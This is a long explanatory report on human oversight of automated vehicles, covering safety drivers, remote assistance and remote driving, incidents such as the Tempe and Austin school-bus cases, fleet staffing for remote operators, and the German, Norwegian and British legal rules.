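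In Las Vegas, the attendant was paying attention but could do little. On 8 November 2017, a Navya shuttle's first day of public service, a delivery truck was reversing into an alley across its path. The shuttle detected the truck at 45 metres, began to slow at 30 metres and was almost stationary when the attendant pressed the emergency stop, about three metres from the truck. The truck kept reversing while the attendant and the seven passengers waved and the attendant struck the window with his palm. Eleven seconds after the shuttle stopped, the truck's front tyre hit it, but nobody was hurt.

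The shuttle had no steering wheel or pedals. The handheld controller, which could have reversed the shuttle or sounded its horn, was in a closed storage space at one end of the cabin. The attendant thought of using it but had very little time. The operator, Keolis, did not intend manual mode to be used in emergencies, although it had told the federal regulator that a trained person would always be in a position to take control.

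The NTSB attributed the collision mainly to the truck driver, who had expected the shuttle to stop farther away. It listed the attendant's inability to take manual control as a contributing cause. Keolis then told attendants to take the controller out at the start of every trip. Eleven seconds is several times longer than most takeovers need, so the attendant might well have prevented the collision if he had been holding the controller.

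The automated system was not driving when a shuttle crashed in Whitby, Ontario, on 16 December 2021. The shuttle veered across the opposite lane, left the road and hit a tree. Its only occupant, a 23-year-old safety attendant, suffered life-threatening injuries, according to police statements in *Durham Police*, published by Today's Northumberland. The police found that the shuttle was in manual mode before and during the crash, with the hazard protection of its autonomous mode switched off. In a January update, they gave no reason for the loss of control and said they were still investigating.

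Durham Region Transit (2022) confirmed that the attendant was operating the shuttle, which was not in passenger service, and expected him to recover fully. The crash is therefore not evidence that a safety driver failed to correct an automated system. It does suggest that a shuttle needs good manual controls and protective systems that still work when a person drives it. The crash still affected a trial in Toronto of a shuttle from the same manufacturer. The City says the province suspended its approval for the trial.

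### The case for a safety driver, and its limits

Many jurisdictions require a safety driver because a system under test will make mistakes, and somebody has to catch them before they hurt anyone. In one case from Uber's records, an oncoming vehicle entered the test car's lane. The operator took over and steered away, hitting a parked car but probably preventing something worse. Accident statistics understate what safety drivers achieve, because when a takeover succeeds completely there is no crash to record.

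The Uber crash in Tempe is a reason not to rely on a safety driver alone. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's system was driving, partly because the radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the pedestrian moved. The car's standard emergency braking prevented the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. Boredom doesn't affect a modest automatic system like this, and it might have done more good than the safety driver.

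When Uber resumed testing nine months later, it kept Volvo's automatic braking on, put two people in each car and limited the speed to 25 mph. If the driver looked away for several seconds, a new camera sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. Drivers could spend no more than four hours of a shift at the wheel, with a break after two. These measures seem more promising than reminding drivers again to concentrate, because they are designed for drivers whose attention will lapse.

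### Why results with a driver do not settle results without one

The crash record of a vehicle with a safety driver may not show how much its automated system has improved. For example, if the system makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 hours and the driver misses one mistake in ten, the vehicle crashes once in 10,000 hours. If engineers reduce the mistakes to one in 5,000 hours, but the driver, with less to do, now misses half of them, the vehicle still crashes once in 10,000 hours. Without a driver, the old version would crash once in 1,000 hours and the new one once in 5,000.

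Takeover counts are useful, but a takeover doesn't always mean the system failed. The Oxfordshire drivers also intervened because they were nervous or wanted to prevent a jolt to their passengers. One driver said of the kerb that "maybe we didn't give it the chance". In the last week he didn't intervene, and the bus didn't touch the kerb.

Early takeovers can also hide faults. In *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera (2026) discuss an earlier interview study of 26 safety drivers, who steered or braked pre-emptively to cope with defective software. If a driver always intervenes before a difficult junction, the manufacturer may never learn what the vehicle would have done there.

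Engineers can simulate what would have happened without the takeover, but the result depends on their assumptions. When Volvo simulated the Tempe crash, it assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian walking in a straight line at a constant speed. Other road users may also react to the vehicle's actions, and those reactions are harder to reproduce.

An automated system may rely on the safety driver. Uber's software held back the brakes partly because its designers expected the driver to act. Removing the driver would mean changing the software, and the earlier test results would then be for a different system.

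In Oxfordshire, the minibus completed both services without a safety incident or near miss. But the project had left the bus's function for passing stationary vehicles switched off, so whenever a parked or stopped vehicle blocked the lane, the bus stopped and the safety driver steered round it.

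## How does a remote operator help a vehicle with nobody at the wheel?

Unlike a safety driver, who has to notice problems unprompted, a remote operator usually receives a question about a vehicle that has slowed or stopped, and has at least a few seconds to answer. But the operator has not seen what led up to the question, sees the street only through the vehicle's cameras, and may have other vehicles waiting.

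### One request, step by step

The vehicle must first detect that it has reached the limit of what it can handle. It can do this by running several perception programs on the same sensor data and comparing their results. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with two monitors. One checks for differences between the programs' results, and the other checks for objects unlike anything in the programs' training data. The vehicle can respond by ignoring the program whose results differ, or by switching to simpler software that detects objects from their measured shape. If that isn't enough, it alerts a control centre. If all the programs make the same mistake about an ordinary-looking object, both monitors may miss it, and the vehicle then keeps driving without alerting the control centre.

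Aurora (2026) and six other American companies described the later steps in letters to a US senator, Edward Markey. When a robotaxi from Motional meets unusual traffic controls at a pick-up point, it stops and sends an agent its view of the situation with a proposed plan. The agent, who can see through the outside cameras but not into the cabin, approves the plan or suggests another, such as two consecutive lane changes to get round a blocked area. The vehicle checks its surroundings again at the moment it moves, and stays put if something has entered the path.

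Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, has its vehicles contact a remote agent even in some cases where the driving system could confidently proceed. The system stays in control and keeps making decisions while it waits for an answer. Software sends the request to an available agent certified for that kind of question, which may be as simple as whether the cabin is clean. Agents answer within seconds on average, and Waymo says in its letter that the vehicle resolves the "vast majority" of requests itself before an answer arrives. The vehicle can also reject or postpone a suggestion. In one Waymo example, an agent proposed a path that a cyclist was about to enter, and the car waited for the road to clear. After helping, the agent returns to a pool and takes the next request from another vehicle.

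The reasons vehicles need remote help change as the software improves. In 2022, about 90% of Motional's remote interactions concerned unusual stationary obstacles. Now about 6% do, because its vehicles have become better at changing lanes and going around obstacles. These percentages don't show how far the total number of interactions fell.

### Advice or driving?

Shi and colleagues divide a vehicle's information processing into three stages. In the "sense" stage, software works out where the vehicle is, identifies the objects around it and predicts where they will go. In the "plan" stage, it chooses an action such as waiting or overtaking, then a path, then a speed along that path. In the "act" stage, it turns the plan into steering, throttle and braking. An operator giving remote assistance intervenes in the first two stages, so the vehicle can still reject the help, while an operator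 driving remotely intervenes in the third.

A remote agent can help a vehicle sense, for example by telling it that a shape ahead is a plastic bag, or help it plan, for example by approving a lane change. Six of the seven companies told Markey that their staff give only these kinds of help. Tesla's staff may also drive the vehicle remotely, which Tesla described in its letter as a last resort for when a vehicle is in a bad position and every other action has failed. The operator can take control only when the vehicle is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it no faster than 10 mph (16 km/h). Otherwise, the car would have to wait for a Tesla employee or the emergency services to move it.

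One Waymo tool is harder to classify. If a car has stopped in the lane beside the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained agent can prompt it to move forward at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle, until it is out of the lane. Waymo does not count this as remote driving and says nobody has used the tool outside training. By Shi and colleagues' test, the classification depends on whether the car's own planning software still decides how to make the movement. A person who sets both the speed and the steering angle seems to be doing more than advising. At walking pace, though, the classification matters less than whether the car will still brake for somebody in its way.

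Whether a remote operator drives the vehicle or only assists it determines who has to prevent a collision. A remote driver must watch continuously and needs a fast connection, while an assistant can normally look away once the vehicle is moving again within its operating domain. One operator can therefore assist many vehicles but drive only one at a time.

### What seven companies disclosed

Senator Edward J. Markey sent 14 questions to each of seven companies on 3 February 2026 and published the results at the end of March. All seven refused to disclose how often people intervene, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). May Mobility replied that the companies measure this differently, so the numbers would mislead. Waymo replied that the raw number of requests is not material, since its vehicles resolve most of them on their own.

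These replies are partly right, since a vehicle that requests help early and often may be safer than one that rarely does. But a company could answer the objection by publishing only the cases in which a vehicle could not continue without a person, and none did. A February letter from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey includes an older account. In 2021, an anonymous former Waymo operator reportedly described intervening about 30 times a day, while Waymo had reported 21 disengagements in more than 600,000 miles of driving in 2020. The two figures may count different events, and neither describes the present fleet.

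The companies disclosed more about location and delay. "One-way delay" here means the time information takes to travel between the vehicle and the operator, excluding the operator's thinking time.

| Company | Typical one-way delay | Longest delay given | Where remote staff work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not published | Not published | Texas, Pennsylvania |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms | Michigan |
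| Motional | 300 ms to the operator, 80 ms back | Not published | Nevada |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not published | United States |
| Tesla | Not published | Not published | Texas, California |
| Waymo | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms from abroad | Not published | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines |
| Zoox | Not published | 333 ms | United States |

Motional's two figures differ probably because a vehicle has to compress and send video, while an approval is a tiny message.

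Half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines, and they need a Philippine driving licence but not an American one. No other company in the investigation uses staff abroad. Senator Markey's office calls Waymo's use of overseas agents an unprecedented safety risk because traffic rules differ between countries. Waymo says that it trains these agents on local road rules and reserves collisions and other complex events for a team based in the United States. Only Florida requires remote operators to be in the country, according to Markey's February letter. A foreign licence hardly matters when an agent is asked whether a cabin is empty, but it matters more when the answer depends on traffic law, although good enough training in local rules could make up for it.

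Working hours vary too. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts, day or night. May Mobility's agents work shifts of under eight hours and must take a 10-minute break after every 75 minutes. Rules this different can't all be based on the same evidence about fatigue. Senator Markey's office has asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate, and he is preparing legislation on remote staff's location, qualifications and connection delays.

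### How much does a delay matter?

A vehicle travels 1.1 metres in 250 milliseconds at 10 mph, 3.5 metres at 50 km/h and 7.3 metres at 65 mph. A remote driver sees a picture that is a quarter of a second old, and the driver's command takes another quarter of a second to reach the vehicle. At 50 km/h the vehicle therefore travels 7 metres before even an instant reaction can take effect. A one-second reaction time adds another 14 metres.

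Delay also makes steering unstable. A driver constantly makes small corrections and watches their effect. If the effect appears late, the driver turns too far, notices too late and turns too far the other way. Markey's report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Tesla's limit of 10 mph is a sensible precaution, since a vehicle at that speed travels only about 2 metres during a round-trip delay of 500 milliseconds (250 in each direction).

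A stopped vehicle's surroundings can change while it waits for advice. A cyclist riding at 18 km/h moves 1.25 metres during a network delay of 250 milliseconds, and 50 metres in the ten seconds that an agent might take to look at the scene and answer. The agent's thinking time therefore makes advice out of date far more than the network does. The vehicle protects the cyclist by checking its surroundings one last time before it moves. Zoox makes this argument in its letter, saying its robotaxis would not act on guidance that conflicts with what they detect.

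Markey's office is less confident, arguing that milliseconds count when a vehicle is suddenly in danger and needs guidance. Milliseconds would count then, but no remote assistant could help, because even a quick answer takes seconds. A vehicle that relied on a remote assistant to avoid an imminent collision would be unsafe however good its connection was.

Senator Markey and Waymo also disagree about how much distance affects the delay. Waymo says the route through the network matters more than geography, and that its American centres have the same delay although they are over 1,000 miles apart. Markey's office cites the extra 100 milliseconds of delay from abroad. Light in an optical fibre takes about 55 milliseconds to cover the 11,000 km between the Philippines and California, so distance probably accounts for at least half of the extra delay. The extra delay is too small to matter much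 when an operator is advising a stationary car.

Losing the connection altogether is more serious. Most of the companies say their vehicles then pull over or come to some other safe stop. Aurora's trucks also stop safely if a specialist fails to answer, for example by leaving the freeway lanes. Markey's office takes this as evidence that the vehicles depend on people, which is true of keeping the service running but not of avoiding the next collision. If every vehicle in a district loses its connection at once, the stopped vehicles may block the streets.

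### A wrong answer in Austin

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a vehicle that behaved correctly until a person advised it. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. Texas law requires traffic in both directions on an undivided road to stop for these signals. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

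Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent a prompt to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind followed, so six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody was hurt.

Markey's report cites the Austin case to challenge the companies' assurance that a vehicle will reject bad advice. The case weakens that assurance more for some kinds of advice than for others. If an agent suggests a path, the vehicle can check whether anything is in it. In Austin the path was probably clear, so this check would have found no reason to wait. The car had requested help because its software could not determine a fact with confidence. The agent got that fact wrong, and the car had little basis for overruling the answer.

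The report also raises two possible causes, the agent lacking an American licence and a slow connection. Both seem unlikely, because the agent was in Michigan and the car was standing still in front of a bus whose signals stayed on. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause, but someone who sees the scene for only a few seconds, while other cars are driving past the bus, may misread it more easily than a driver who watched the bus pull up.

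A vehicle could require more confirmation for a "no" than for a "yes", because a wrong "no" may send it past children who are crossing, while a wrong "yes" only makes it wait. Waymo could have a second agent confirm each "no", which would double the work for each such question, or have the car wait until its cameras show that the stop arms have folded. A month before the incident, Waymo had recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update after earlier cases in which its cars passed school buses. The NTSB is now also examining one from 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026).

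### Starting again after a stop

The Waymo in Austin would have caused at most a short delay if it had stayed where it was, but harm became possible when it moved off. In *Automated vehicles*, Kröger and Brettin (2026) study this step, the move out of a minimal risk condition. They find that laws and standards specify in some detail how a vehicle should stop but give little guidance on what should happen next.

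One list gives nearly 30 reasons why an automated vehicle might stop. Some arise inside its operating domain, such as a crash, a faulty sensor, a lost radio link, sudden ice or a passenger who interferes with the driving. Others arise at the edge of the domain, such as incorrect road markings. The rest are events the designers didn't consider or thought too unlikely to plan for.

An automated vehicle can stop without knowing why it needs to, because slowing down and getting out of the way suits most problems, but restarting safely requires knowing the cause. A car that stopped for heavy rain can go on when the rain ends. One that stopped because part of its power supply failed may look just as normal on the operator's screen and then fail again at speed. The operator relies mainly on data from the vehicle, whose sensors may be the problem. The operator may also have to make this difficult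 decision suddenly, after an hour with little to do.

The right decision also depends on where the vehicle is. If it has stopped in a highway lane, the operator has a strong reason to move it at once, even if it can get only as far as the shoulder. But the connection could fail partway, the fault could make the vehicle swerve into the next lane, and drivers already steering around it may not expect it to move. The shoulder is safer, though not safe enough for a long stay. The operator may still leave the vehicle there because it would have to accelerate among fast vehicles to rejoin traffic. City streets are less dangerous because speeds are lower and people are used to stopped cars.

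Sometimes every option is unacceptable. Kröger and Brettin suggest that a vehicle should perhaps not drive in places where the only stop it could make would be too dangerous. Applied strictly, this rule could exclude many bridges and tunnels without shoulders, including some where the vehicle drives well.

EU rules let a vehicle leave its stopped state only when its own checks, an operator, or both confirm that the cause of the stop is gone. In Germany the operator, called a technical supervisor, must approve the manoeuvre the vehicle proposes. Neither set of rules specifies how to handle a partial failure, such as the loss of a backup power supply. Kröger and Brettin worked through five of their reasons why a vehicle might stop, in two sessions with at most eight experts. They considered only private cars, whereas several vehicles in a fleet may need the same stretch of shoulder. Their work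 shows how many decisions a restart can involve, but not how often the difficult ones occur.

A collision in Santa Monica, California, shows why the timing of a remote operator's instructions matters. A Waymo travelling at 17 mph braked but hit a student who had run into the road from between stopped cars, then stopped in its lane. A remote agent in Novi called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press. The student had walked to the kerb on the same side of the street, so moving the car too early could have put her in danger again.

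### How many people does a fleet need?

The average number of operators busy with requests is the number of vehicles, times the requests each vehicle sends per hour, times the hours it takes to handle each request. Suppose 3,000 vehicles each send one request an hour and each request takes 30 seconds. That makes 25 hours of work every hour, so on average 25 operators are busy. The request rate in this example is invented because no company publishes its actual rate.

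A control room with 25 operators would be too small, because requests don't arrive evenly. If they arrive independently of each other, the number in progress will vary around 25 with a standard deviation of 5, and about 35 operators would be enough nearly all the time. Small fleets need more operators per vehicle. With 120 vehicles, an average of one request is in progress, and the same margin of two standard deviations requires about three operators, or one for every 40 vehicles, compared with one for every 86 in the large fleet. A fleet of ten vehicles would still need an operator on duty, who would have an average of five minutes of work an hour.

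The best-known real figure is from Waymo, which says in *Advice, not control* (2026) that on 17 February 2026 it had 3,000 vehicles and, at any given time, about 70 agents on duty worldwide, including the team that deals with collisions. The total workforce, including people employed by contractors, is probably at least 300, because keeping one desk staffed for all 168 hours of a week takes more than four people working 40 hours each.

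In its letter to Markey, Waymo treats the ratio of operators to vehicles as confidential, but these two figures imply one agent on duty for about 43 vehicles. Many of the 3,000 vehicles are charging or parked at any moment. The fleet drives over four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles an hour. If the average speed is 15 mph, some 1,600 vehicles are moving at a time, or about 23 per agent. By comparison, the Copenhagen metro had one person in its control room for about every seven trains at busy times.

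A high ratio of vehicles to operators may mean that the vehicles seldom need help or that operators answer quickly, but a company can also reach it by letting vehicles and their passengers wait. Judging the automation by this ratio therefore also requires knowing the waiting time.

Now suppose every vehicle in the example sends ten requests an hour instead of one. Answering all 30,000 requests an hour would take 250 operators, and 70 operators can answer only 8,400. The queue becomes very long, but it eventually stops growing because waiting vehicles send no new requests. The 70 operators release 140 vehicles a minute, and each drives for six minutes before it needs help again. At any moment, about 840 vehicles are driving, 70 are getting an answer and nearly 2,100 are standing still in the queue. Each waits about 15 minutes for 30 seconds of help.

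A company can call in more staff during such a surge, but it will rarely have 180 people to spare. Zoox says it monitors how busy its operators are and, if necessary, transfers requests to another centre or makes fewer robotaxis available. Software that lets the vehicles handle the situation without sending a request would help most.

### When many vehicles ask at once

The calculation for a normal day assumes that vehicles run into problems independently of each other, which isn't true in a power cut. On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut off electricity to almost a third of San Francisco, and the traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes they ask an agent to confirm that they may go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in these requests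 caused a backlog and delayed the answers. Cars waiting for an answer added to the traffic jams.

*Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, by the county's transport authority (SFCTA), puts the number of stalled robotaxis at over 1,500. That figure probably counts stops rather than separate cars, because Waymo told the state regulator that 829 of its vehicles had operated in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. Somebody had to go and retrieve a car by hand at least 63 times. Waymo's vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one that caused the power cut.

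The number of junctions alone doesn't explain the backlog. If all 7,000 crossings had required a 30-second answer, agents would have had 58 hours of work. That would have kept fewer than six agents busy over the 11 hours, or 58 agents if all the requests had come within one hour. Waymo may have had fewer agents on duty in December than the 70 it reported two months later, and agents were also serving other cities. Even so, something else must have gone wrong. The requests may have come in short bursts, or answers may have taken much longer than 30 seconds in gridlocked streets. There may have been too few agents with the right certificate, and cars that never got across may have sent repeated requests.

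Smith, a law professor, speculates about another possible explanation in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. Smith says companies in the industry often have poor systems for sorting and assigning requests when staff are overloaded, which can cause delays that lead to further delays. Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Answering requests in the order they arrive then wastes effort, because the first car in the queue may be unable to move until another has gone. The safety researcher Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the stoppage looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars.

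That description may be too favorable. Waymo told the regulator that its cars wait until an agent has dealt with the request. Smith argues that if this means standing in a live lane where a human driver would not, Level 3 would be a more fitting classification. The same backlog would have done much less harm if the cars had pulled over while they waited, provided they could find a free space.

The backlog also made it harder for the city to reach the people who could have helped. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reported that emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported that one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. At a hearing in March, Waymo said that the surge in requests from vehicles had also slowed its answers on the hotline. A fire chief who needs a particular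 car moved should not have to wait behind hundreds of routine requests.

Waymo eventually suspended the service, had its cars park and returned them to their depots in waves. It now gives its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out, and has set up a system for ranking problems by urgency. The first change should prevent many requests for help in the next power cut. The second might help when something else disrupts a whole fleet, such as an earthquake or wildfire smoke, but the first won't. Waymo apologised at the hearing but would not tell the city's supervisors how long its cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more capacity to respond.

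San Francisco's next large stoppage came on 4 July 2026, when dozens of Waymos stalled in traffic as crowds left the fireworks over the Golden Gate Bridge, according to The Next Web's *Waymo's robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026). KQED (2026) reported that more than 30 blocked the show's only parking area for hours. ALT 98.7's *4th Of July Gridlock Causes Self-Driving Cars To Die* (2026), a radio station's summary of NBC News reporting, attributes the stoppage to heavy traffic and unplanned road closures, which drained some cars' batteries so that they had to be towed. None of these accounts mentions a backlog of requests.

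More remote agents could not have recharged those cars, but remote staff might have helped earlier in the evening by sending cars with low batteries away before the roads filled up. Once the batteries were empty, the number of recovery crews limited how quickly the cars could be retrieved. The staffing formula also applies to these crews, but with a far longer handling time. If each of the 63 retrievals in December took 45 minutes, they took 47 hours in total, not much less than 7,000 answers of 30 seconds each. The crews also had to get through the same traffic jam that trapped the cars.

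## What human oversight does the law require?

Most legal systems require some human involvement, but they differ on whether that person must be on board, whether they must watch all the time, and who pays when something goes wrong. German law requires a technically qualified person to be available to every Level 4 vehicle in regular service, but it doesn't set a number of remote agents. American law also set no number for Waymo to have on duty when San Francisco lost power.

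The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which most European countries have joined, requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. Under Article 34bis, in force since July 2022, a vehicle meets this requirement while it uses an automated driving system that complies with national technical rules and national law on its operation. The article doesn't specify who should supervise the vehicle, so each country has had to decide for itself.

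### Germany: a supervisor who need not watch

Germany added sections 1d to 1l to its Road Traffic Act in 2021. The federal government proposed them in its *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* to move driverless vehicles from trials into regular operation, at first in defined areas.

The vehicle must be able to drive in its approved area without manual intervention or constant monitoring. *Autonomes Fahren* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2026), a paper by the German parliament's research service, lists the other abilities it must have. If the vehicle could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, for example because a parked van blocks the lane beside a double line, it must enter a minimal risk condition. It must then propose a manoeuvre and send the technical supervisor the data needed to judge it. It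 must also check any manoeuvre the supervisor specifies and refuse one that would endanger people. If the radio link fails or an intruder gains access to it, the vehicle must stop safely by itself.

The technical supervisor must be a natural person who can switch off the automated driving and release manoeuvres. Section 1f of the act gives this person four duties:

- assess a proposed manoeuvre and release it if it is suitable
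- switch off the automated driving when the vehicle signals that this is necessary
- evaluate the vehicle's reports about its own condition
- contact the passengers and secure the scene after the vehicle has put itself in a minimal risk condition.

Each of these duties begins when the vehicle reports or does something. Between reports, the supervisor may look away, and one supervisor may oversee several vehicles.

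The *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (AFGBV), an ordinance from the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr (2022), sets the supervisor's qualifications. A supervisor needs training from the manufacturer, a driving licence for that class of vehicle, and a degree or state technician's certificate in mechanical, automotive, electrical or aerospace engineering. Anyone with more than three penalty points is ineligible. The supervisor may use helpers without such a degree if they have worked in transport or with motor vehicles for at least three years. Helpers must train with the manufacturer at least once a year and pass a practical test with simulated faults. One engineer and several former bus drivers could therefore staff a control room.

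That mix seems sensible. An engineer is better placed to judge whether a failed part makes it unsafe to continue, but engineering has little to do with the question about a school bus's signals that the agent in Austin answered wrongly. But companies consider the required qualifications too high, according to a Fraunhofer study that the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages summarise.

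After a stop, the AFGBV also requires the supervisor to find out what triggered the minimal risk condition, and whether it was necessary, before ending it. If the cause was a defect, a person must drive the vehicle manually until it is repaired. This rule does not distinguish serious defects from minor ones, so an operator needs people who can reach its vehicles even if nobody rides in them. If the stopped vehicle endangers traffic, the supervisor must have it removed at once and investigate afterwards from the stored data.

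Much of the work the law requires takes place before the vehicle leaves the depot. Each day the keeper, the person or company running the vehicle, must have someone test-drive it and then check its brakes, steering, lights, tyres, chassis and sensors. A full inspection is due every 90 days and the official roadworthiness test every six months. The people responsible for this work need a master mechanic's certificate or an engineering qualification with three years' experience.

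Bitkom, the digital industry association, objects to these rules in *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026). It considers the fixed 90-day interval disproportionate and the daily test drive unnecessary because the vehicles continuously diagnose themselves. Self-diagnosis can miss faults that its designers didn't think of, which is a good reason to keep some inspections. But an interval that ignores how far the vehicle has driven is hard to defend, and a town with two shuttles must spread the cost of a qualified inspector over only those two vehicles.

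Kleemann and Arzt (2021) pointed out in *Das Gesetz zum „autonomen“ Fahren in Deutschland* that the German act makes keepers, not drivers, responsible for these duties, and that a private owner could hardly meet all its requirements.

Under German law, a vehicle's keeper must compensate victims whether or not anyone was at fault, and a technical defect is normally no excuse. Victims can claim directly from the keeper's insurer. The law presumes that an ordinary driver who causes damage was at fault, but it doesn't presume this of a technical supervisor, who is liable only for a negligent or deliberate breach of duty. For injuries caused by automated driving, the act doubles the maximum compensation to €10 million.

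The insurer may then try to recover the money from the manufacturer, but this is difficult because the insurer has to prove a software fault with limited access to the data. A new EU directive on product liability should help, because it explicitly counts software as a product and eases the burden of proof where the technology is too complex for a victim to show the defect. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law.

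The Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA), which issues operating permits for vehicles, said on 27 April 2026 that no vehicle in Germany had one for Level 4, so nobody was using this system. The keeper also needs a state authority's approval for the operating area, and companies fear that procedures will differ between states. The KBA's president proposed a uniform national rule at a hearing in February, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Verkehrsausschusses* (2026). The duties of supervisors are probably a smaller obstacle than the lack of common international rules, which the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages identify as the main complaint of industry and researchers.

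### Why German trials still have somebody on board

Germany has about 250 test vehicles for Level 3 or 4, which run under a different rule from vehicles in regular operation. Section 16 of the AFGBV allows a test only if a reliable technical supervisor on site permanently monitors the vehicle and somebody can override the system on the spot at any time. A technical supervisor in a test therefore does the work of a safety driver, while one in regular operation waits for signals in a control room.

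The ordinance requires a supervisor "on site" rather than "in the vehicle", so someone in a car behind might conceivably satisfy the first condition, but the second condition makes it much more practical to put the supervisor on board. The KBA can exempt a test from many other rules, and an amendment of May 2026 added Germany's general vehicle construction rules to the list, but the ordinance does not let it waive section 16. A test permit normally lasts up to four years and can be extended by two years at a time.

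Munich's transport company received such a permit in August 2026 for three electric minibuses in the district of Gern. Safety drivers monitor the minibuses throughout the trial, and the minibuses carry no passengers at first, ecomento reports. Selected test users may ride later if the first phase goes well. The permit requires a safety driver however well the system performs, so the driver's presence does not by itself show that the minibus cannot manage without one.

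The rule protects the public during development, but tests with somebody ready to intervene are weak evidence of how a vehicle would perform on its own. Under the ordinance, a state authority that approves an operating area may ban passengers and freight for an initial period. An operator could use that period to gather better evidence by running its vehicles empty, with the supervisor in the control room.

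### Driving from a desk

In Germany, a technical supervisor in a control room approves manoeuvres but does not steer. The Bundesministerium für Verkehr's *Straßenverkehr-Fernlenk-Verordnung* (2025) regulates remote driving separately. The ordinance took effect on 1 December 2025 and covers trials on public roads for five years, according to the law firm CMS's *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren*.

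The driver works in a control centre, according to Bird & Bird's summary, *Germany*. The vehicle may not have an automated driving system. Shi and colleagues call a whole trip driven this way "continuous remote driving", and a short intervention when a Level 4 system gets stuck "event-based remote driving".

German law thus allows an empty driver's seat in two ways. The Road Traffic Act lets the vehicle drive itself while a person responds to its requests for help, which saves labour if those requests are rare. The remote driving ordinance lets a person drive the vehicle from a desk, relying on the connection. This saves labour only between trips, for example when nobody has to go and collect a rental car that a customer has parked.

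### Norway: the permit sets the conditions

Norway's 2017 law on trials of self-driving vehicles leaves most decisions about staff to the individual permit. It calls for gradual testing, according to how mature the technology is. According to *Veiledning til søker*, the guide for applicants from the public roads administration (Statens vegvesen), anyone who wants to run a trial applies to the administration, even for a closed or private site, and can expect an answer in about a month. Traffic must be at least as safe during the trial as it would have been without the vehicle.

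The application has to name the operators and a safety officer, all of whom are natural persons. The operators carry out tasks during the drive, and each needs a valid licence for the type of vehicle, sufficient training and an understanding of how the system works. The applicant describes what they do and how they relate to any driver. The safety officer is responsible for keeping the trial within the law and the permit's conditions, and must ensure safety when the vehicle runs without a responsible driver.

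The guide doesn't require the operator to sit in the vehicle or the safety officer to watch it. An applicant has to convince the administration that its arrangement is safe on a particular route with a particular system. The police, road owners and sometimes railway owners may comment first. If a route needs many special measures, such as lowering speed limits and removing pedestrian crossings, the administration may judge it unsuitable.

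To add or replace an operator, a permit holder usually only has to tell the administration beforehand. Extra vehicles, technical changes or a longer trial require a new application. Removing the safety driver from the vehicle changes the operator's role and the risk assessment, so it can hardly count as a minor change. The holder must investigate every accident and potentially serious incident, and must submit a final report, with a version for publication, within six months of the trial's end.

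This flexibility suits a small number of trials. The administration can require a safety driver on a street full of cyclists and accept remote supervision on a quiet road. But the flexibility gives a company planning a large fleet less certainty than the German rules, which set the requirements in advance. A permit can also end early if the road or traffic conditions change.

### United Kingdom: no authorisation for a vehicle that needs watching

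Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle travels autonomously only if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately in the driving. A bus that still needed a safety driver, on board or in a control room, would therefore not meet this definition. The government must also set safety principles that aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

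Under the act, an authorised vehicle can travel with or without a "user-in-charge", a person in the vehicle who must take over when asked. This person is immune from prosecution for how the vehicle drives itself, but remains responsible for matters such as insurance and seat belts. Journeys without a user-in-charge need a licensed operator, which must detect and deal with problems during the journey. The operator may do this from a distance, and its staff don't have to watch constantly. Using a vehicle with neither a driver nor such an operator will be an offence.

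The company that puts the system forward for authorisation, called the authorised self-driving entity, is responsible to the regulator for how the vehicle drives and can be fined or lose the authorisation. Victims can get compensation more easily because the insurer pays first and may then claim the money back from whoever was responsible, including the manufacturer. The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 set up this arrangement, and the new act extends it to authorised vehicles.

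British law on taxis and buses assumes a driver, so passenger services can use a separate permit that sets those rules aside for up to five years. A taxi-like service needs consent from the local licensing authority, and a bus-like service needs it from the franchising authority where one controls the local buses. Permit holders must also report on what they do for older and disabled passengers. This matters when there is no driver or attendant to put out a ramp.

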